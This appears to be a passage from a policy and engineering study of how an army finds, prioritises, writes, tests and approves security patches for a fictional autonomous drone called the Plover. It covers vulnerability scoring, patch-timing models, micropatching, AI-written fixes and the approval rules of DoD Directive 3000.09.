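The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that someone will try to exploit a catalogued flaw in the next 30 days. A statistical model recalculates it daily from evidence such as published exploits and recorded attacks. EPSS works well for sorting thousands of flaws in an office network, but the Plover's message reader is private code, so its flaws have no catalogue entry and no forecast. For the components the manufacturer bought, the forecast mostly reflects attacks on ordinary computers.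 If a military intelligence service saves its exploit for the first day of a war, there will be no earlier attacks with it to include in the model's data.

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, uses a decision tree instead of a number. The owner answers questions about exploitation, exposure, how easily an attacker could automate the attack, and the effect on safety and the mission. The answers lead to one of four actions: defer the fix, include it in the next scheduled update, release it ahead of schedule, or install it immediately. Owners may redraw the tree. In one drawn for the Plover, the decompressor flaw would wait for the next scheduled update because no attacker can reach it. The settings flaw would get a fix ahead of schedule, or an immediate one if technicians found malware on a maintenance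 laptop.

A decision tree suits weapons best of the three methods because it takes the mission into account and lets an officer see which answer led to which action. But a wrong answer, such as the team's mistaken belief that nobody can reach the decompressor, will lead to the wrong action.

Rating flaws one at a time also misses the danger of attackers combining them, which AI has made worse. Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who commands the Pentagon's cyber defence, said in September 2026 that defenders used to concentrate on critical vulnerabilities, but attackers with AI can now chain together seemingly insignificant ones. He was speaking about networks rather than weapons (DefenseScoop, *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’*, 2026). On the Plover, a minor flaw that reveals a technician's password and another that lets technicians edit settings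 could together be as dangerous as a critical one.

### How five weapon programmes judged threats

Judging how a vulnerability would affect a mission takes people who know both the weapon and its likely enemies. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Cybersecurity Requirements for Weapon Systems* (2021) examined how officials did this for five American systems already in service: the B-2 bomber, the weapons package of the AC-130J gunship, a military radio system, a missile-warning and jamming system for Army aircraft, and the Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile. The last of these, which tracks and attacks air-defence systems, is the most similar to the Plover, but the audit did not examine autonomy.

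The auditors found that officials for all five programmes had followed the department's risk rules and obtained an authorization to operate, which is an official's formal acceptance of a system's security risk. They had also updated their security requirements as intelligence about threats changed. In one programme, staff talked through possible attacks in a tabletop exercise and used the results to choose the parts of the mission that penetration testers should focus on. The auditors praised such practices and made no recommendations.

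The DoD Inspector General's findings are much more favourable than those of GAO's 2018 review, in which one programme had corrected only one of 20 known vulnerabilities, but the two are compatible. The Inspector General checked whether officials assessed threats and updated requirements, but did not publish how many vulnerabilities remained or how long repairs took, and did not choose the five systems at random. Even so, the audit shows that formal risk management can reach a weapon long after it enters service. The Army began fielding the missile-warning system in 2003, and the system received its authorization under the current rules in 2019.

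### Calculating the exposure window

Once the team decides to fix a flaw, the speed of the whole process matters more than how fast the programmers work. The exposure window is the sum of five delays. The table gives invented figures for the missing length check in the Plover's message reader, counted from the day the first aircraft entered service.

| Delay | Days |
|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 900 |
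| Deciding on and writing the repair | 14 |
| Testing and approving it | 120 |
| Delivering it to the bases | 10 |
| Installing it on all 400 aircraft | 240 |
| **Exposure window** | **1,284** |

The software stays vulnerable for about three and a half years, and the army doesn't know about the flaw for the first 900 days. Programming the repair takes only 14 of the remaining 384 days. Halving that time would save a week, while halving the installation time would save four months.

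The total does not show how exposure differs between aircraft. If technicians update the fleet at a steady pace over the 240 days, the average Plover waits 120 days. Suppose 100 of the 400 are stationed near the enemy. If technicians update the fleet in random order, those 100 would be exposed for a total of 12,000 aircraft-days during installation. If technicians start with those 100, they finish the group in 60 days, with an average wait of 30, and its exposure drops to 3,000 aircraft-days. The exposure of the whole fleet stays the same, but much less of it occurs where an attack is likely.

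Release schedules can delay fixes further. RAND, an American research organisation, found that minor software updates came every 20 days on average for mobile phones but every 178 days for industrial control systems, which, like weapons, control machinery. With a regular 178-day cycle, the fix for a flaw found at a random time would be released an average of 89 days later, even if someone could write it at once. An army therefore needs a way to release urgent fixes outside the schedule.

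### When to install a patch

Speed has its own risk, because a faulty patch can disable a system that no enemy has touched. Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002), in *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, weighed this against the risk of an attack during the wait. They count time, t, from the release of the patch. In slightly simplified notation, F(t) is the probability that the patch has a fault nobody has noticed yet, and B(t) is the probability of a break-in if the owner has not installed it. R is the cost of recovering from a faulty patch, A the cost of installing it and L the loss from a break-in. The owner should install the patch at the earliest time when

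F(t) × R + A ≤ B(t) × L

The probability that a patch is faulty, F(t), falls with time as other users report faults, while the probability of a break-in through the unpatched flaw, B(t), rises as more attackers learn of it. If installation costs almost nothing and a break-in costs C times as much as a faulty patch, the condition for installing the patch becomes F(t) ≤ C × B(t).

To estimate F, Beattie and colleagues examined 136 publicly catalogued flaws from 1999 to 2001, of which 112 had patches. The makers later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches, about 18%, and three of the replacements were faulty too. The median time before a problem was found was 17.5 days, but one took 500. Discoveries of faults slowed after about 10 days and again after 30, so they suggested these as good times to patch when administrators can't estimate B. Twenty faulty patches are a small sample, and attackers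 now have much faster tools, so the 10- and 30-day figures are mainly of historical interest, though the reasoning behind them is still sound.

It needs one important change when applied to a weapon. An office benefits from waiting because other customers install the patch first and discover its faults. In a footnote, the researchers admit that their advice would work much less well if everyone followed it. Nobody else flies Plovers, so with waiting alone, a patch would be as risky on day 30 as on day one. F falls only while the army is testing the patch, first in a laboratory and then perhaps on a few aircraft. The consequences also differ from an office's, since a bad patch to the flight-control computer could crash the aircraft.

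The Plover's patch might have a 10% chance of being faulty at release, with every 15 days of testing halving that chance, and a break-in might do four times as much harm as a faulty patch. If the cumulative probability of a break-in grows by 0.1 percentage points a day in wartime, the expected harm from a break-in first exceeds that from a faulty patch on day 14. In peacetime, with a tenth of that break-in risk, this happens on day 40. How soon to install the same patch therefore depends on where the aircraft are and what the enemy is doing.

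However, the researchers' claim that total risk is lowest where the two curves cross is not true in general. Total risk is lowest when one more day of testing reduces the risk of a fault by as much as it adds to the risk of attack. With the figures above, that happens on about day 3 in wartime and day 53 in peacetime. Under the crossing rule, the army would install patches too late when danger is high and too early when it is low. Ioannidis, Pym and Williams later built a richer model for large organisations, which treats each new patch as a shock to both the secrecy of data and the availability of the system.

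### Whether fixing flaws makes software safer

All this effort assumes that a program becomes safer as people find and fix its flaws. Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), doubted that the benefit was large enough to measure. He considered a researcher who has discovered a flaw. If the researcher tells the maker, the maker publishes a patch and attackers go after everyone who hasn't installed it, which causes damage P. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless someone else finds the flaw. In the worst case that person is an attacker, who does damage S in secret before the flaw becomes public and causes P as well. With r as the probability of rediscovery, reporting the flaw reduces the expected damage only if

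r × (S + P) > P

If secret attacks do half as much damage as public ones, r must be more than two-thirds for a fix to be worthwhile. That threshold is high for consumer software, but it may be much lower for a weapon. The army controls every Plover and doesn't have to publish its patches, so P may be small, while a surprise attack at the start of a war could be disastrous. If S is 19 times P, fixing the flaw is worthwhile once r exceeds 5%.

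Rescorla also looked for signs that programs run out of flaws. He plotted how many flaws people found in each quarter after release for four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0, and found no convincing decline in any of them. If people keep finding flaws at a constant rate for years, the supply must be very large, and fixing one hardly reduces the number left for an attacker to find.

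His data had a serious weakness, because the public catalogue he used didn't reliably record when a flaw had entered a program. Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), solved this by tracing each flaw through the complete change history of OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers prioritize security. They studied 15 versions over seven and a half years. Of the 140 vulnerabilities reported in that time, 62% had been there since the first version. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. They estimated from a fitted model that people had found about two-thirds of these old flaws by the end of the period.

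Progress was slow, though. Half the old flaws that people eventually found had survived for at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter also could not measure how hard people had searched, so part of the decline may reflect people losing interest. And they chose OpenBSD because its developers looked for flaws, which makes it a favourable case.

*Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* (Shi, Zou and colleagues, 2022) extended the OpenBSD study to 22 years and added nine years of the Firefox browser. In both programs, the number of known vulnerabilities per line of code generally fell with time. But the density of flaws in new code rose and fell without a clear trend, so recent programmers were not reliably writing safer code. A tenth of the OpenBSD flaws lasted more than seven years. For buffer overflows, the type of flaw in the Plover's message reader, the median lifetime fell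 from 1,073 days for those introduced before 2011 to 603 days for later ones. Some of that improvement may not be real, because the study ended in 2020, too early for a flaw introduced in 2018 to have lasted seven years.

These studies support fixing flaws more than they support Rescorla's doubt, at least in code that stays mostly unchanged. In the last OpenBSD version that Ozment and Schechter examined, at least 61% of the lines dated from the first one they examined. The Plover's owners could expect a similar benefit if they repaired old code and added little new code. An army that adds new features in every security update may introduce flaws as fast as it removes them.

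### How often two searchers find the same flaw

The case for a quick fix also depends on r, the chance that an enemy will find a flaw the army already knows about. RAND's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon, 2017) tried to measure rediscovery by checking how many of more than 200 zero-day vulnerabilities had become publicly known. A private source had collected them between 2002 and 2016. According to CyberScoop, outsiders had found 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. A zero-day stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years.

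Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, counted cases in which different people reported the same flaw to the software's maker. Of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, 12.7% were discovered independently by at least two people. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. An earlier version of the paper put the Chrome and Firefox rates about three percentage points higher because it included some false duplicates, which came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting a flaw twice. The researchers corrected the rates after checking the records by hand.

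The results differ partly because the studies measured different events. Herr and colleagues looked at popular products that many people were searching for flaws at once, and over 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. RAND followed a secret collection of flaws until they became public. Neither study observed the event that matters most for weapons, which is a hostile intelligence service finding a flaw and telling nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND figures, and Ablon warned that those figures apply only to similar collections.

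Even the low estimate is worrying over a weapon's lifetime. It puts the chance of rediscovery at only 0.87% over a 90-day delay, but at 40% over 14 years, and the Plover will fly for 25. The army may also have few friendly researchers looking for flaws in its private code, while a capable enemy has a strong motive to study it.

AI search probably makes rediscovery more common. Rescorla assumed in his calculation that people find flaws in random order. He noted that if everyone found them in the same order, someone else would soon find any flaw that its discoverer kept quiet. When many people run similar models on the same code, they may find flaws in a more similar order. A post on the programming forum Hacker News quotes OpenAI as saying that its security tool independently identified patterns matching four of six flaws later fixed in dnsmasq, a small open-source networking program. That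 share is far above the rediscovery rates from 2017, but it comes from one program, and OpenAI has an interest in publicising its successes.

Stanton said that the number of zero-days had also increased tenfold. Defenders can use the same AI tools to find and remove flaws sooner, so AI does not necessarily favour attackers overall. But it does weaken the old argument that a known flaw can be left unfixed because nobody else is likely to find it.

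### The danger of a public patch

Once a patch is published, an enemy programmer no longer has to find the flaw independently, but can compare the software before and after the change and work out what was wrong. For open-source components, the repaired code is public, sometimes before the maintainers announce the flaw. Publishing a patch therefore puts every unit that has not installed it in more danger.

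In 2017, RAND put the median time to build a working exploit for a newly found flaw at 22 days, according to Federal Times, and AI tools have probably shortened it. If the maintainers of an open-source program on the Plover published a flaw and its repair together, the army and the enemy would learn of the flaw on the same day. With the delays in the table above, the last aircraft would get the patch 384 days later. An enemy who needed 22 days would have a working exploit against part of the fleet for almost a year.

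Administrators were already slow to install patches a quarter of a century ago. Beattie and colleagues cite research showing that attacks on a flaw peaked long after its patch came out, because so many administrators had not installed it. An army can keep patches for its own code secret only up to a point, because an enemy who captures an updated Plover and an older one can compare the two versions to look for the flaw that was fixed.

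The army can reduce the danger while it waits. It might switch off the vulnerable function, ban maintenance laptops from other networks, or keep the affected aircraft away from the enemy. Beattie and colleagues left such measures out of their model, which covers only services that must keep running. In peacetime, grounding the aircraft for a few weeks may do the least harm. In war, the army may need every aircraft in the air and have to accept the risk.

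### Patching under strain in 2026

American officials described this conflict between patching and operations at a Defense Intelligence Agency conference in August 2026. Their accounts, reported in Breaking Defense's *Why patching networks against cyberattacks is ‘very scary’* (2026), mostly concern military and intelligence networks. Roger Greenwell, chief information officer of the Defense Information Systems Agency, said that companies were issuing patches faster than he had ever seen and that his staff were working very hard to keep up. But the systems support operations that can't easily stop, and Greenwell said, "We can't afford the downtime."

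With so many patches, officials have less time to study each one. Colin Hankey, a chief information officer at the State Department, said that his staff could no longer work out exactly what a patch would affect before installing it and had to accept more risk than they used to. In Beattie's terms, the rising threat of attack is pushing owners to install patches while F is still high.

When the war between Russia and Ukraine began, US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces, struggled to decide whether it could safely interrupt systems for updates. "The original thought was we're going to just stop patching," recalled Elizabeth Durham-Ruiz, the command's deputy chief information officer. Officials found this untenable and instead set up a team to review every authorised interruption. Durham-Ruiz compared patching to maintenance on an aircraft or submarine,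 which nobody would trust if it weren't maintained. A short pause in patching can make sense in a crisis, but without an end date, known flaws accumulate just when the enemy has most reason to exploit them.

A patch that arrives on time may still not work. Edacheril Matthew, chief information officer of the Defense Intelligence Agency, described a case at the same conference. One of the agency's security tools had found a zero-day in a company's product, and the company issued a patch several weeks later. The agency scanned the product again, found that the patch had not worked, and had to go back to the company for another.

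## Writing, testing and approving a fix

The failed patch at the Defense Intelligence Agency left open a flaw that its maker thought was fixed. On an armed aircraft, a bad fix could also break a working function, such as the order to return to base. An army therefore has to write the fix, test that it works and breaks nothing else, and get officials to approve it. In the invented timetable for the Plover's missing length check, deciding on and writing the fix took 14 days, and testing and approval took 120.

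### Changing source code or machine code

The simplest repairs start from source code. A programmer adds a few lines that compare each message's length with the size of the memory block and discard any message that is too long. A compiler then translates the source code into machine code, producing a new version of the whole program. Reviewers can read the change, and the manufacturer can keep it in every later version.

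Rebuilding, though, shifts everything after the extra lines in memory, so the new program may differ from the old one in many thousands of places, even if nearly all the differences are only changed addresses. A newer compiler can cause deeper differences by reordering calculations, making a function slower or removing a check that it treats as unnecessary. To avoid this, the manufacturer has to keep the source code and the exact compiler, settings and purchased components from the original build.

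When an army lacks the source code or build tools, because they are lost or belong to a supplier, engineers have to alter the machine code itself. They start by finding the instructions that copy the message into memory. They overwrite one of these with a jump to an unused area of memory, where they put the length check, the instruction they displaced and a jump back. They don't insert the check in place because that would make addresses used elsewhere in the program wrong.

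The new code must preserve the contents of the processor's registers, the small storage locations where the surrounding program keeps its working values. If it overwrites a register that holds the number of messages still waiting, the program may fail later, in a part with no obvious connection to the patch.

A repair like this might change four bytes of a two-megabyte program and add 40 more in an unused area. Testers can see exactly what changed, which is a big advantage over a rebuilt program. But the installed program no longer matches any source code, and each further patch of this kind makes it harder to understand.

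### Assured micropatching

DARPA, the agency that ran the AI Cyber Challenge, also funded Assured Micropatching, a research programme to make patching faster and safer for old programs in critical systems when the source code or build process is missing. DARPA wanted patches that change as few bytes as possible, so that engineers can prove that the rest of the program still behaves as before. It aimed to cut the time needed to test and install a patch from months to days.

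On the Plover, the work would begin with the machine code and a description of the repair, perhaps taken from a newer, public version of the same component. A decompiler would need to translate only the message reader and the parts of the program that exchange data with it back into something like source code. An engineer would compare the result with the public version, find the faulty function and write the repair in a few lines of ordinary source code.

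A special compiler then turns those lines into machine code that fits into the old program. The new code has to use registers that are free at that point, stay within the available space and read each value from wherever the old program keeps it. Draper, a research laboratory in Massachusetts, built a tool called VIBES for the programme. It expresses these requirements as constraints and uses a solver to search for instructions that satisfy all of them.

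Finally, software compares the old program, P, with the patched one, P′. If L is the longest message that fits into the memory block, the engineers want to prove two statements about every possible message m:

- if m is no longer than L, then P′(m) = P(m)
- if m is longer than L, then P′ discards it

Testing could never establish this, because even a 100-byte message can take more than 10²⁴⁰ forms, and testers can try only a tiny fraction of them.

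Draper released VIBES as open-source software. Tools like this show that engineers can automate much of the work on a small patch, but they are weak evidence of how often the method would succeed on a weapon. The proofs rely on a mathematical model of the processor, and such models often leave out timing, which matters to a computer that has to move the control surfaces many times a second. The proofs also cover only the difference between the two programs, so any other flaws in the old program remain. A micropatch is little help when the whole design is at fault, as in the weapon whose unencrypted internal network exposed an administrator's password.

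### Patches written by AI

AI systems can now write many patches without human help. In DARPA's 2025 contest, they repaired most of the planted flaws they found. The remaining worry is that a patch can pass every test and still be wrong.

Suppose a model repairs the Plover's message reader by shortening overlong messages instead of discarding them. The program no longer crashes, so the fuzzer finds nothing, and all ordinary messages still work. But if the operator sends a message listing the 12 corners of a search area and the patched program keeps only the first eight, the Plover will search an area with a different shape, which might include a friendly base. The patch would remove the security flaw, but an honest operator could now trigger the same dangerous error by accident.

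A person could make this mistake too. The best protection is a test that somebody wrote from the specification, without looking at the patch. If the same model writes both the patch and the test, it may misunderstand the message format both times, the problem of shared blind spots that Ghanem analysed. Trying to prove the two statements above would also expose the error, because the patched program would fail to discard an overlong message. Such a proof is equally convincing whether a person or a machine wrote the patch, so micropatching and AI could work well together, though somebody still has to state correctly what the patch should do.

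### Regression testing

A regression test checks that a change has not broken something that worked before. Engineers usually add a test each time they repair a fault, so a weapon that has been in service for years may have thousands of tests. Engineers first run the quick tests, which check single functions, and then fly simulated missions. Next, they install the patched software on real flight computers in a laboratory and feed them artificial sensor readings. Finally, they conduct a few real flights.

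To test the length check, testers would first confirm that the original exploit no longer works. They would also try a message of exactly the maximum length, since programmers often get such limits wrong by one. Then they would send the patched Plover messages from every version of the ground station still in use. If an old version pads its messages with blanks, the Plover might discard an order to return to base.

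Most of this can be done quickly. If the Plover has 3,000 simulated missions and each takes two minutes, ten computers can finish them overnight. Real flights take far longer. To be 95% confident that a patched Plover fails on fewer than one flight in 1,000, the army would need about 3,000 flights without a failure, because 0.999 to the power of 3,000 is about 5%. At six hours each, that is 18,000 flying hours. Fifty flights without a failure would show, with the same confidence, only that it fails on fewer than about 6% of flights. Both figures hold only if the test flights resemble real missions, and an enemy will look for conditions that nobody tested.

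The army therefore has to rely heavily on simulation, and the results depend on how accurately the simulator models real conditions. If the simulator's engineers modelled the radio as either working or dead, no simulated mission will show what happens when the link cuts in and out.

### What a change triggers under Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DOD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) also contains rules specific to changes in American autonomous weapons. The presidential memorandum NSPM-11 set a deadline of 3 September 2026 for updating the directive, so a newer version may differ from the 2023 rules described here.

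After a weapon's initial operational testing, any change must go through appropriate checks and tests to make sure that critical safety features still work. The directive calls for automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The tests must also identify any new operating states. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, can then order more tests of each new or revised state. If the possible transitions between states have changed, the whole weapon may need another round of operational testing.

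The directive defines an operating state as "a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system". Read literally, this definition would make every altitude and every fuel level a separate state, so engineers have to choose which differences matter. They might give the Plover five states: transit to the search area, supervised search, unsupervised search, attack and return. In supervised search, it has a working datalink and an operator who can call off an attack, while in unsupervised search it has no link. The table shows which direct transitions the software allows.

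| From | To transit | To supervised search | To unsupervised search | To attack | To return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Transit** | – | yes | no | no | yes |
| **Supervised search** | no | – | yes | yes | yes |
| **Unsupervised search** | no | yes | – | yes | yes |
| **Attack** | no | yes | yes | – | yes |
| **Return** | no | no | no | no | – |

Engineers call this a state transition matrix. It allows 11 of the 20 possible transitions. The bottom row is a safety feature, because a Plover that has turned for home can't go back to searching or attack anything.

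Some changes also need approval from senior Pentagon officials. Most autonomous weapons have to pass a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second. A modified weapon has to go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it.

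Several kinds of weapon are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and operator-supervised ones that defend bases, ships or vehicles against attacking equipment such as missiles. War on the Rocks explains that existing review processes already cover such defensive systems, which have been around for decades. Changes to exempt weapons still have to be tested. A patch can also end the exemption, for example by giving a semi-autonomous drone a mode in which it is meant to pick its own targets. The drone then becomes a modified weapon that needs senior review.

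The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review and its requirements in cases of urgent military need. The waiver does not apply to the separate section on testing, so a programme can't use it to skip regression tests.

### Three changes to the Plover

The missing length check looks like the easiest case. If the patched program simply discards an overlong message, the Plover's states, transitions, algorithms and targets stay the same. The safety tests should be enough, and the fix needs no senior review.

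But suppose the programmer has the mission computer restart after an overlong message, which is a common way to recover from bad data. The Plover now has a sixth state, restarting, and ten more possible transitions to check. If the computer always enters the transit state after restarting, an enemy could send one overlong message while the aircraft is returning, and it could then fly back to the search area and attack. The bottom row of the original table would still look safe, because the software allows no direct transition from return to attack. The directive's rules on new states and changed transitions are meant to catch this kind of mistake, but they help only if the testers notice that restarting is a state.

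The second change is to the datalink timeout, which is how long the Plover goes without a signal before it treats the link as lost. In supervised search, the Plover announces each attack and waits 20 seconds so that the operator can call it off. In unsupervised search, nobody can call off an attack, so the software requires a higher score from the target-recognition model before it attacks. Engineers discover that an enemy can exploit a flaw in the reconnection procedure. As a stopgap, they raise the timeout from ten seconds to 60 so that the Plover reconnects less often.

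This changes one number and none of the table's entries, but it disables a safety feature. With the old timeout, the Plover always detected a dead link before the 20 seconds were up and switched to the stricter standard. With the new one, it can announce an attack over a dead link, wait for an answer that can't arrive, and fire at an object that it would have rejected under the stricter standard. Testers won't find the problem with a five-second interruption, and may miss it with a five-minute one if the target appears near the end. They need an interruption of about half a minute that begins just before the announcement.

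The directive defines the matrix only as describing a system's ability to move between states, so it is unclear whether a new timeout changes the matrix. It is safer for engineers to record the conditions for each transition as well as whether it is possible, which makes the change obvious. Whether the patch needs senior review is also harder to decide than its size suggests, because the reviewers approved a weapon whose operator could stop an attack or whose software would apply a stricter standard.

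The third change is a retrained target-recognition model. The enemy has begun covering its radar vehicles with a new kind of netting, and the manufacturer trains the model on 5,000 pictures of it. Retraining changes millions of numbers inside the model but leaves the program code the same. The directive's wording suggests that this counts as changing the algorithm, though one could argue otherwise because the code is the same. The directive requires tests to confirm that "autonomy algorithms can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data".

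Whether the retrained Plover needs a new senior review depends on how broad the first approval was. If the officials approved attacks on radar vehicles with any camouflage, that approval probably covers the new model. If the manufacturer also teaches the model to recognise missile launchers, the set of targets has changed and the case for another review is much stronger. Programme offices have an incentive to seek broad approvals, since each one saves later reviews. But officials who give a broader approval know less about the version that will fly. The retrained model also needs extensive testing, and a neural network's behaviour is hard to validate.

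A Pentagon working group can advise on whether a weapon needs senior review, but only when the organisation that owns the weapon or another authorised office asks. The public can't check the outcome of these judgments. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that a Pentagon spokesperson said in September 2023 that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon. There are therefore no public figures for how many patches have led to a new review, or how long those reviews took.

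### The duty to make weapons easy to reprogram

Although the directive slows some changes, it also requires reviewers to verify, before an autonomous weapon is fielded, that tests "have demonstrated that the system can be reprogrammed with sufficient rapidity" to correct unintended behaviour in time. The Department of Defense does not specify a number of days, but for a weapon that misjudges targets, "in time" might mean before the next mission.

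This is one of the few rules that deal with patching before the first flaw appears. It gives the army a reason to buy source code, build tools and a test laboratory along with the aircraft, since a manufacturer would struggle to demonstrate quick reprogramming without them. But a demonstration at the start of a 25-year life is weak evidence that the software can still be reprogrammed quickly in year 20, when the engineers who took part may have retired and the compiler may no longer run on any computer the army owns. The directive requires monitoring after fielding to identify when changes to the weapon or its surroundings call for more testing. Repeating the reprogramming demonstration every few years would also make sense.

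Easy reprogramming also helps an enemy who gets access to the update process, so the army needs to be able to change the software quickly while making it hard for anyone else to do so.

### The 2026 revision and the dispute over speed

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version of the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Before NSPM-11, the directive's last major update took effect in January 2023. NSPM-11 also ordered a review every year. *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The rules for patching a Plover could therefore change two dozen times over 25 years of service.

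The White House argued in the memorandum that earlier administrations had burdened the military with "undue bureaucracy" while rivals went on deploying AI and autonomous technology. It ordered the removal of unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. CSIS makes a similar argument from the war in Ukraine, where Russia is fielding autonomous drones and learning from each engagement. On this view, cautious officials tend to overlook the harm in delay, which gives the enemy time to improve.

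The argument for speed is stronger for security patches than for new weapons, because delaying a patch leaves armed aircraft in service with a known flaw, while the army can keep using its old drone if a new one is late. If the Plover's testing and approval took 30 days instead of 120, the last aircraft would get its patch 294 days after the flaw's discovery instead of 384, a reduction of nearly a quarter.

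The memorandum also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and calls for rigorous testing and security measures. One provision, which directly affects patches, requires contracts or other means to ensure that no company can, without the government's knowledge and approval, disable or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on. This followed a dispute in February and March 2026 in which the Pentagon took coercive action against Anthropic, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The company had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance.

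Under that provision, the Plover's manufacturer, unlike a phone maker, could not send the fleet a new target-recognition model on its own initiative. That protects the army from unwanted changes and from a supplier whose systems an enemy has broken into. But an urgent repair also has to wait for a government official, even when the supplier has it ready.

Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, objected to the rushed schedule in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, a week after the memorandum. He warned that weaker safeguards and disrupted reviews could lead to weapons killing American troops, allied forces or civilians. He added that an enemy could have a reason to manipulate a hastily fielded weapon into causing an accident. The United States relies on other countries' permission to use bases and fly over their territory, and those countries might withdraw that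 permission after an accident.

A hacker who moved the Plover's search boundary over a friendly village would therefore do far more diplomatic damage than damage to the village. Gallego asked how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk of such manipulation, and whether it had studied the threat to its bases. He also asked about friendly fire, civilian harm and the briefing of allies, and requested answers by 26 June. About a week after he sent the letter, he had not heard from Hegseth's office, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

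Gallego's concern about manipulation is well founded, but it doesn't always favour slower approval, because an enemy can exploit an unpatched weapon as well as a poorly tested one. The two sides' arguments apply to different changes. A length check that doesn't change the weapon's states or targets should be approved quickly, but a new target-recognition model should not. The 2023 text already separates these to some extent, so an update could speed up small repairs without changing the senior review. Cutting testing for all changes alike would save the most time on the changes that most need testing.

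A defense official told NOTUS that a human operator "has always been in the loop" under the directive. That is hard to reconcile with the 2023 text, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but defines autonomous weapons as ones that can attack without further action by an operator. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update at the Pentagon, was not very worried about a revision, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He thought Congress should pass a law setting out the human role in decisions about force. The Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, which would make them harder to drop in a yearly revision. It would also require the department to tell Congress about incidents with autonomous weapons.

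The revision could also change how much software the rules cover. CSIS wants the definition of an autonomous weapon to include command software that selects targets and assigns drones to them, even if it runs in a headquarters. Just Security also called for updated definitions, though not an overhaul. Under the CSIS definition, a patch to a targeting network could need the same tests and reviews as a patch to the Plover. There is a good argument for that, since an error in the network could misdirect hundreds of drones. But command software changes far more often than flight software. Without a quick way to approve minor changes, the wider definition would slow the military down, and CSIS wants it to move faster.

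### Accepting the security risk

A patch that passes the directive's tests still needs a security decision, because an American weapon can't be used without an authorization to operate. Traditionally, assessors compare the system with a long list of required security measures, and an official signs the authorization, which usually lasts up to three years.

The official has accepted the risk of one version of the system, and a patch creates a new version. Programme staff can often record a small repair as routine, but a significant change may need a new assessment. The prospect of another assessment gives staff a reason to delay or bundle patches, even when each patch would make the weapon safer. Requests can also queue up. If an office can assess 10 changes a month and receives 14, it will have a backlog of 48 after a year, and a new request will wait almost five months. AI tools that find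 and repair flaws faster would lengthen the queue unless assessment also speeds up.

Under a continuous authorization, the official approves the process that produces the software instead of each version. Pentagon guidance from 2022 requires the programme to monitor the system's security constantly, defend it actively against attacks, and build its software in an approved way with automatic security checks. If the Plover's length check passes those tests, the programme can release it without another signature. The official can withdraw the authorization when monitoring shows that the risk has grown.

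In September 2025 the Pentagon announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, which is meant to extend this approach to the whole department. It replaces an older framework that officials criticised for relying on static checklists and manual work. Its five phases cover designing, building, testing, connecting and operating a system, and it relies on automation and continuous monitoring.

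Continuous authorization suits a network of servers better than a drone. Servers can report their condition every minute, while a Plover in a sealed container reports nothing, and one that flies with its radio off can only be checked after it lands. When officials reviewed the prototype of the Army's battlefield network in 2025, it also lacked basic records of what its users did, and officials can't monitor a system without logs. A continuous authorization based on poor data might be worse than a periodic one, because patches would go out quickly and nobody would see any harm they did.

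New Pentagon rules on software written with AI add another check. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 and applies to the department's software in general, not specifically to autonomous weapons. The instruction encourages the use of AI but classes the resulting code as "unverified input", which must pass the same reviews and security tests as code written by hand. Developers remain fully accountable for the code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical to safety or security.

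An AI system might repair 50 flaws in the Plover overnight, but an engineer who needs half a day to review each patch will take 25 working days to review them all. The army can shorten this by having several engineers work in parallel or by giving them proofs and test results to check. If it pressures them to approve patches faster without that help, the human review could become a formality, as it does when an operator approves whatever appears on the screen.

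The instruction also requires a record of the models, versions and significant datasets used to write or test software, comparable to a software bill of materials. If researchers found in 2030 that a certain model tended to write code that cut messages short instead of discarding them, the army could look up every patch the model had written. Harper adds that developers may not enter non-public military code into AI services that the department has neither approved nor hosted on its own systems. An engineer therefore can't paste the Plover's message reader into an unapproved commercial chatbot, even to make an urgent repair.

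Britain has gone further in moving responsibility to the people who run a project. Under the Ministry of Defence's Secure by Design policy, introduced in 2023, projects no longer seek a one-off accreditation from a separate security authority. The senior official in charge of the project is accountable for its cyber risk from first design to disposal, and the team must keep assessing that risk. If Plover were British, its team could approve an urgent patch without waiting for an outside accreditor.

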